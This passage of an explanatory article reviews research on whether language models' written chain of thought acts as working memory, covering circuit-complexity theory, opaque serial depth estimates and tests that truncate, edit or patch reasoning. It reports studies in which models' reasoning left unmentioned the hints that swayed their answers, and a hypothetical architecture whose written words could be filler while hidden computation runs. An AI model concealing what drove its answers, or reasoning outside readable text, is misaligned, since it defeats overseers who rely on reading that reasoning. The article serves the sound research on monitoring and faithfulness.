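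The count of ten assumes that the model follows the ball one swap at a time, but it could combine the swaps before working out where the ball is. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement of the cups. The network can combine swaps 1 and 2 at one position while it combines swaps 3 and 4 at another, then combine the two results, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left. If a round also takes six layers, 60 layers allow ten rounds, which is enough for $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ swaps.

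Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a general version of this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. For any process with a fixed number of states, some transformer with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers can follow it through $n$ steps. Thirteen rounds take 57 layers, so a 60-layer transformer could in principle follow $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ swaps. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, in which the best-matching positions share all the weight equally, and a slightly modified normalisation step.

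With only three cups, there is an even shorter method. Number the cups 0, 1 and 2, and count in remainders after division by 3. Swapping cups $a$ and $b$ moves a ball from cup $x$ to cup $c - x$, where $c = a + b$. For cups 0 and 1, $c$ is 1, so a ball in cup 0 moves to cup 1 and the other way round, while a ball in cup 2 goes to $-1$, which is the same as 2, and so stays where it is. After $n$ swaps the ball is in cup

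$$x_n \equiv c_n - c_{n-1} + c_{n-2} - \dots \pm x_0 \pmod 3$$

This is one long sum, and attention can gather all its terms at once, so the number of layers doesn't have to grow with $n$ as long as the network's numbers are precise enough to hold the sum. The three-cup example therefore illustrates the simple count well but doesn't prove that a model needs to write. Nobody has found a comparable formula for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

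### What the theorems say about written steps

That belief is about a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input gets. Many simple gates can work in parallel in each round, but their total number can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding and multiplying large numbers are in TC0, but following a ball under five cups through any number of swaps probably isn't.

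Transformers that answer immediately can only solve problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with majority gates. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Each layer then has a fixed depth, and because the number of layers is also fixed, the whole circuit does too. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions.

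Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. Later work tightened the result for very short chains.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
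| In proportion to $n$ | Any process with a fixed number of states, including five cups |
| Up to a power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the longer chains, the proof uses a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the earlier moves, attends to the last step at which the machine was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote. The written tokens therefore store the machine's history, and the activations select the item needed for the next step and compute the update.

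Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result using circuits. With $T$ written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, roughly because it can write down the output of one gate at a time. They also found that written steps helped shallow transformers combine long sequences of rearrangements, a task closely related to the cups problem.

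These theorems come with several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit.
- The network's numbers have a precision of about $\log n$ bits. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer without written steps is weaker still and can't even compute a majority over long inputs.
- The results for longer chains use idealised attention and a modified normalisation step, like the 2025 proof.
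- The claim that some problems really need the written steps depends on TC0 being smaller than the classes above it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it does, the gap may not exist.

The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The negative results hold for any weights, but they concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular 60-layer model will fail at 20 swaps or at 20,000.

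### What happens when transformers learn such a task

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore tested trained models in their 2025 paper. They gave small transformers 100 million sequences, each made up of as many as 1,024 rearrangements of five items. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the combined result so far. They measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate.

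For models with 6 to 24 layers and a fixed width of 512, the number of layers needed was close to

$$d = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. A model that worked one step at a time would need layers in proportion to $n$. In these models, doubling $n$ required only 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the proof, so they had probably learned something like the parallel shortcut.

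Width helped much less. In the 6-layer models, doubling the width added about 7 rearrangements, so going from 512 to 1,024 raised the limit from about 23 to 30. This supports the distinction between bandwidth and depth, because the wider models could store more at every position but could follow only slightly longer chains. The theory predicts the same for filler tokens, which add positions but not layers.

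However, these models were trained only on this task. An ordinary language model is trained on few puzzles of this kind and may never learn the shortcut, so its real limit could still be closer to the simple count of ten swaps than to 8,192.

The shortcut can also be impractical. The same paper shows that $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers are enough to tell whether a route connects two points in a network of $n$ points. A 32-layer transformer could therefore handle 128 points, but the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens to work in, or about 2 million in this case.

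### How deep are real models without text?

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, since one model's layer may do more than another's. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds: four additions, then two, then one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

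Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The bound grew much more slowly than model size, and it depends even less on text length. For the largest model, it is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so the maximum length contributes only 340 of the 11,662.

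At the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a slightly different count, which for a standard transformer comes to roughly

$$L \cdot \bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the length of the text. For our 60-layer model, with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 and doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

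Most of these operations add up numbers inside matrix multiplications, so 5,160 operations amount to far fewer than 5,160 steps of reasoning. In the cups example, six layers perform 516 operations for one swap.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown only slowly in recent years. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The large improvements in reasoning since GPT-4 therefore can't come mainly from longer chains of computation inside a single pass. Developers have instead lengthened the chain by having models write more.

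Some of the intermediate state therefore has to pass through the text if a problem needs more dependent steps than the layers can fit in, even with shortcuts. If the problem needs fewer steps, the activations could already have reached 29 when the model writes "36", and we can't tell from the architecture whether they had.

Depth also doesn't determine how far a model gets without written reasoning. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (2026), the forum user MBaert gave OpenAI models long calculations with written reasoning switched off. On versions designed to prevent guessing from statistical patterns, Astra did about three times as well as any other model tested. Depth alone can't easily explain this if Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, although a model could also improve by learning better shortcuts.

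### Architectures that break the rule

The rule that results can only move up through the layers applies to ordinary attention. In a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM, each position passes a state to the same layer at the next position, so a chain of steps can run along the text without moving to a higher layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of a network with such layers grows with $L + T$, while an ordinary transformer's depth grows with $L$ and only the logarithm of $T$. Some current models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, mix the two kinds of layer. Sheffield and colleagues found that Kimi K3 has markedly more depth per layer than standard transformers.

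MBaert describes another exception in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times for each token. To save memory, different rounds can share space in the cache. If there are ten rounds but only five slots, round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored, so round 1 of the next token reads the result of round 6. A deep result has then returned to a shallow stage without becoming a word, and this can happen again at every token. The written words in such a model could be arbitrary filler while a long calculation runs through the cache. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works, but someone replying to the post argues that the company's statements imply the model has no recurrence of this kind.

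It can also be unclear what counts as readable text. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a passage by refining a draft over many passes, and each pass hands an intermediate state to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, put its depth at up to 608,016 if people can't read those states, and at 23,571 if they can. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B, comes to 21,235 with the same automatic tool. (This is above Sheffield and colleagues' maximum of 17,000, but the two studies count operations differently.)

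## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

When a model working on the pen problem writes "3 × 12 = 36", its activations may already contain the final answer, 29. One way to test whether it still needs the written 36 is to change it to 35 and see whether the model answers 28 or 29. As in the experiment on mice, the strongest evidence that it does would be a mistake that matches the altered content, in this case an answer of 28.

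An edit like this also changes the activations. The network computes new keys and values for the 35 and every token after it, but those for the question stay the same. If the layers worked out 36 while processing the question, that result would survive the edit. An answer of 28 shows that the model used the written number, but doesn't show whether the text or the activations computed from it should count as the working memory. An answer of 29 suggests that the model used the numbers in the question, or activations computed from them.

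Researchers interfere with written reasoning in six main ways:

| Intervention | In the pen problem | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after "36" and demand an answer | Whether the model can already answer at that point |
| Plant an error | Change 36 to 35 and let the model continue | Whether later steps use the number in the text |
| Paraphrase | Write "three dozen make thirty-six" instead | Whether the exact wording carries anything beyond its meaning |
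| Delete a step | Remove "3 × 12 = 36" and keep the rest | Whether the answer needs that step when the others are there |
| Resample | Let the model write a different first step and continue, many times over | Where the original step tends to lead |
| Plant a hint | Add "A professor thinks the answer is 31" to the question | Whether the hint changes the answer, and whether the text mentions it |

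### Causal effect and faithfulness

Written reasoning has a causal effect on the answer if changing the reasoning, while leaving the question alone, changes the answer. For a question $x$, the original reasoning $c$ and altered reasoning $c'$, the effect on the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, c') - P(y \mid x, c)$$

If changing 36 to 35 in the written reasoning raises the probability of answering 28 from 1% to 90%, the effect is 89 percentage points. This is different from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning accurately describes what influenced the answer.

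Written reasoning can be faithful without affecting the answer, or the reverse. A model could work out the 36 internally, write it down and never use the written number. The text would then be faithful but have no effect on the answer. Or a professor's hint could lead the model to write a slanted argument for 31, and that argument could then cause it to answer 31. In that case the text affects the answer, but it isn't faithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

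Much of the evidence against written reasoning concerns faithfulness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the reasoning stays roughly constant in such comparisons while the answer changes, so the bias seems to affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

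In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and its training than on size. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

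But a hint that the text never mentions can still act through the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x_h$ the question with the hint added, and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

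$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the old reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% at first, 25% with only the hint added, and 40% with only the reasoning changed. The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

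With a hint from "a Stanford professor", the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning didn't seem to mention the professor. For Llama 3 8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets. When they put the answer in metadata tags instead, most of the influence was direct. (Their automatic judge caught only 31% of the mentions of a hint, so some of these texts may have mentioned it after all.)

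If a model doesn't mention the hints it used, it is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning, but this is a much smaller problem for the idea that the text is a working memory. Prefrontal activity can control a movement without indicating what caused it, and the criteria include the causal effect but not the indication of causes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which suggests thinking of the text less as a narrative of how the model reasoned and more as a scratchpad that helps with sequential memory and planning.

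### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many of these tests standard in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

Later work with larger models shows the same variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and made them answer. A second model read the same partial text and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from the beginning, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started not far above chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then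 improved at almost the same rate as the second model's judgements. GPT-OSS fell somewhere between these two patterns.

The written reasoning on MMLU therefore contributed little to the answer. By stopping the models early with a classifier trained on their activations, Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, but only 30% on GPQA Diamond.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment when the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

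$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For example, if the confidences for five sentences were 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary would be the fourth sentence. Even when confidence grows smoothly, one rise is the largest, so finding a boundary doesn't by itself show that the decision was sudden. But for gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the texts analysed, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels after that rise.

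The boundary often came long before the reasoning ended. Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23% of the text, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often kept hedging and rechecking afterwards, with little effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the process without influencing it.

They tested this by adding or subtracting up to 5 from some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it and cut off the rest. With half the numbers altered, these rates fell to 72% and 27%.

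The comparison is a little uneven, because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the later part was corrupted, but had no such text to rely on in the other case. "Epiphenomenal" is also slightly too strong. If the model ignored the later text completely, altering half the numbers in it couldn't have changed 28% of the answers. More likely, the model still reads the later text, but when that text is intact, it only confirms an answer the model has already reached.

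Scalena and colleagues, again using a classifier that reads the activations, could remove up to 55% of the reasoning by stopping it at the boundary. Accuracy fell more when they stopped earlier. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b kept 98% of its accuracy when they removed 26% of the text, and 89% when they removed 39%. Cutting at a fixed point, regardless of the boundary, was much worse, lowering accuracy from 80% to 57%.

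The study doesn't show how often models need their text, because it excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without it. In the remaining cases, before the boundary, the model often held a temporary answer with considerable confidence and then revised it. Texts with such revisions were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). This pattern looks like transformation in steps (criterion 4). After the boundary, the model mostly kept one result and needed no further text to do so.

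### Where a sentence leads

A forced answer shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop. It may not reveal the importance of a sentence that contains no part of the answer but starts the calculation that produces it.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so its reasoning initially led toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led it to 19. The model never answered correctly when the researchers forced an answer right after this sentence, but its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply when they let it continue.

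To measure such effects, they had the model write 100 continuations that included a given sentence $S$ and 100 in which it wrote a new sentence $T$ at that point. They kept only the cases where $T$ meant something different from $S$, and compared the resulting answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

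The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. The model writes all the continuations itself, so this method avoids a weakness of the others, which give the model text that it would never have written.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had the most influence on the answer. Sentences that carried out a calculation had less, although they were the most common type and had ranked highest when the researchers used forced answers. For example, once a sentence states the plan to convert a number to decimal, the calculation that follows is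 largely predictable.

The influential sentences are therefore often ones that state a goal, and psychologists first borrowed the term "working memory" with goals and subgoals in mind. The less influential calculations may still be necessary. If the model leaves one out, it will probably write it a few sentences later, so the calculation's measured importance will be low even though the answer depends on it.

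A second experiment supports the main result. The researchers blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. These effects agreed with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, for sentences close together.

### Deleting one step at a time

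Deleting a step takes much less compute, and works even on models whose weights aren't public. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also presented each sentence alone and counted how often the model still gave the same answer, which they call sufficiency.

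| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics | Sufficiency, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 39.8% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish genuine reasoning, where individual steps matter, from decoration, where neither the steps nor the text as a whole makes much difference. In a third mode, scaffolding, the model needs to write something, but no particular step is essential. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi K2.5 on school mathematics. The model got 96% right with written reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting a step almost never changed the answer.

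The 2% in mathematics may not be due to the lack of reasoning, however. When Kimi had to label film reviews as positive or negative without reasoning, it got only 3% right, while random guessing would get about half. Something other than a lack of reasoning must have gone wrong there. The researchers tried three ways of asking for a direct answer and got 0% each time, which rules out some formatting problems but doesn't explain why the result was below chance.

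A more general difficulty is that a step can look unused because another step repeats its content. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29. Check: 29 + 7 = 36." If we delete the first step, 36 still appears twice, and if we delete the second, 29 still appears in the check. Deleting any one step leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may depend completely on the text.

Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a model had $k$ independent routes to the answer, deleting one step could disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity should be no more than $1/k$. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply 1,000 routes for judging a film review, which is absurd. But the inequality gives only a maximum number of routes. With just two complete routes, deleting any one step leaves the other route intact, and necessity is zero. Low necessity therefore can't distinguish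 a text that the model ignores from one that contains two complete routes to the answer.

High necessity is more informative, as long as the model treats the shortened text as real reasoning and doesn't react to the gap itself. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, since o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had that training. One of their main contrasting cases is Grok-4, whose reasoning mode had a necessity of 1.4% on film reviews. But xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it as lacking such training because of how it behaved in tests like these, so their argument is partly circular.

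### Planting a wrong number

The best evidence that the written reasoning corresponds to working memory comes from long multiplication. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to multiply numbers by writing out every digit and carry. Its accuracy was close to perfect with the written steps. When they trained it to answer directly, it had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

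They then changed one number in the written steps, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a person would after misreading the carry. Across 9,999 multiplications of four-digit numbers, the final result was consistent with the altered number in 7,383, or 74%.

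Nearly half of the failures came from shortcuts. When multiplying 7967 by 1000, for example, the model copied the 7967 and ignored an altered carry. In many other failures, the model added up its partial results wrongly, so those cases don't show that it ignored the changed number. The success rate was higher on a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. In that task, each written total feeds into the next.

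For these tasks, the text clearly has the causal control that criterion 5 requires, and the answers change to match the edited content. But the model had learned only to follow one written procedure, so its training did little to encourage another way of getting the answer, while a general-purpose model has more freedom to use one.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the written reasoning of Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. In the mathematics problems, they changed a number or an operation. In the other tasks, they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. They then sorted 21,238 continuations by whether the model ignored the error, explicitly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer.

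| Task | Accuracy without interference | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The pen problem is much like a GSM8K question. If we changed the 36 in Gemma's written reasoning to a 35, Gemma would probably still answer 29. It couldn't have retrieved the original 36 from the cache at that position, because the network would have processed a 35 there. It would have to rely on the question, other steps or activations computed from them.

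Explicit corrections are harder to interpret. If the model writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the error didn't change its answer, so a test that looks only at answers would count the text as unused, even though the model compared it with something else. The line between ignoring and correcting an error depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the cases. Among continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share counted as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of those instructions. The share that followed the error is more reliable. Two people who labelled 500 cases agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error, although they thought the automatic labels for BIG-Bench Hard counted too many cases as following it.

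Planted claims also differ from what the model would have written itself. Gemma wouldn't normally assert a wrong answer with great confidence in the middle of correct reasoning. If it then gives that answer, it may be deferring to a confident statement rather than retrieving a stored result. Changing numbers tests retrieval more directly. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed them in 64.5% of cases, 16 times as often as in GSM8K. False claims had far less effect on the computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (19–24%). The kind of error therefore matters too, although difficulty explained far more of the variation across their whole data.

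### Keeping the words and changing the activations behind them

None of these edits can separate the text from the activations computed from it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, separated the two without changing the words. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about made-up names, such as "the owner of Dax is Wug" and "the brother of Wug is Tiv", so it couldn't know the answers from training. Each question required two to six lookups, and the model wrote down the name it had found at each step.

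For each step, the researchers prepared a second version of the list that led to a different name. They ran the model on it and saved the activations at the tokens where it wrote that name. Then they inserted these activations at the same step of the original run, leaving the original name in the text. This method is called activation patching. If the model gave the answer that followed from the other name, it had used the inserted activations at that step.

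At layer 8 of 36, it did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activations at random positions. From layer 20 on, the patches had no effect, presumably because the name had already passed from lower layers to later tokens. So the written step matters here, but later tokens get its content from the activations at that position. When the written word and the activations differ, later tokens usually reflect the activations.

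The researchers also edited the written names, and the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, by 11.4 points on matched items and by 20.2 points on the easiest ones. An edited name visibly conflicts with the facts in the prompt, and the model may react to that inconsistency.

At least part of the gap has another explanation. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the keys and values of the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas an edit to the text replaces the name in every layer. Even when the researchers patched the relevant fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, so patches of this kind seem somewhat weaker than edits.

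Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, got a very different result for the same model. They replaced the activations at all the reasoning tokens in one layer with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They did the same at random other positions. Leaving aside some adjustments for very small effects, their score for a layer is

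$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a drop in the log-probability of the answer, and negative scores count as zero. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly require general knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored zero in every layer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4, which hadn't had the same training for reasoning.

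A zero doesn't prove that the model didn't use its text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a lower layer may already have copied the relevant information to other positions, so a patch at the reasoning tokens in a higher layer would come too late. Their detailed comparisons also used only 20 questions per model. The difference between 0 and 76.9% probably reflects the tasks as well. Qwen3-4B may have encoded whether a StrategyQA statement was true before it wrote anything, but it had to look up the brother of Wug.

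### Why difficulty matters

Most of these findings make sense if a model depends on its text mainly when it can't get the result any other way. The pen problem needs only one multiplication and one subtraction, which the layers can do in a single pass, and the question is still in the context. If the written 36 is altered, the model can work out the correct value again, and that value competes with the altered one. When a small model multiplies two four-digit numbers, the original numbers are also still in the context, but it can't redo dozens of dependent steps in one pass, so it has to use the carry written in the text.

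How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. They could read the full 671-billion-parameter model's final answer from its activations early in the reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, their early predictions were little better than chance, and the answer became readable mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

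A model also has to be good enough to use what it writes. Qwen3-4B relied on its written names about equally however many lookups a question required, but Qwen3-1.7B relied on them less as the number grew. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches changed the smaller model's answer as predicted in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. This may help explain an older result. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its text more than both smaller and larger models from the same family. The smaller models may have been unable to use their reasoning well, while the larger ones often didn't need it.

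Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the position of the commitment boundary depended mainly on the model family rather than on difficulty. But they had excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where difficulty should matter most.

Training for reasoning also affects how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. Although judging a film review is easy, deleting a sentence from o4-mini's reasoning changed its answer 88% of the time. Jia and Mu seem to have found the opposite effect, since a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed planted errors less often than Gemma did. The two results are compatible if such training teaches a model both to use its steps and to check them. That model would do worse when a step is missing but would often detect a wrong step.

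### Content or room to compute

Written reasoning could help a model even if the model never used the content, because each token adds a position whose activations could hold results unrelated to the words. Changing a number or paraphrasing a sentence leaves most of these positions in place. So if the answer stays the same after such a change, the text may still have helped by providing extra positions for computation. Researchers can test this by replacing the text with filler tokens such as dots.

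In long multiplication, the answer seems to depend on the content of the written steps rather than on their wording or the number of positions they provide. Zhu and colleagues removed words like "carry" and "digit" from the steps and trained the model on the remaining numbers and symbols. This made the text almost unreadable and gave the network fewer positions, but accuracy hardly changed. They could also replace the digits of a step with vectors that encoded them, with almost no loss of accuracy. But when a carry was wrong, the result was usually wrong in the same way.

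## Taking the written reasoning away

When researchers edit a model's reasoning, the model still has text to work with. They can also forbid written reasoning and make the model answer at once. If it still solves the pen problem, it may have worked out the 36 internally, or it may have seen the problem in training and remembered the answer, 29.

Such a test therefore has to keep the model from writing anything useful and make it unlikely that the model remembers or guesses the answer.

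### Making a model answer at once

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without chain of thought ("No-CoT"). Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

Users can't switch off the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) therefore wrote the opening of the model's reply himself and counted every reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The company that relayed the replies might have left out some of the reasoning, but Greenblatt thought there was slightly less than a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated Gemini's scores. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, and the model still failed at tasks that are very hard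 without reasoning.

A model that answers immediately can still use its cache, so it may compute an intermediate result partway through the question and retrieve it at the end.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Most of these studies use two-hop questions, which need an unstated intermediate fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate fact is that she was born in 1984. But a model's training data probably includes many documents that mention both Johansson and the United States, so the model could answer without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might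 have appeared together in the training data.

Greenblatt made such connections unlikely by combining unrelated facts. One of his questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He took several further precautions:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
- He avoided phrases that work like names. The network can turn "17th US president" into Andrew Johnson almost as soon as it reads the phrase, which removes one of the hops.
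- He checked that a model knew the separate facts. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of them right, and when it could reason in writing it got 96.8% of the combined questions right.

If a model knows the facts but fails when it can't write out its reasoning, it has trouble combining them. A correct answer is harder to interpret, since researchers can't tell from even a well-designed question how the model got it. To show that the model held the intermediate fact, they have to find that fact in the activations, change it, and see whether the answer changes.

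### Following two hops through the layers

We can write a question with $k$ hops as a chain

$$e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, k-1$$

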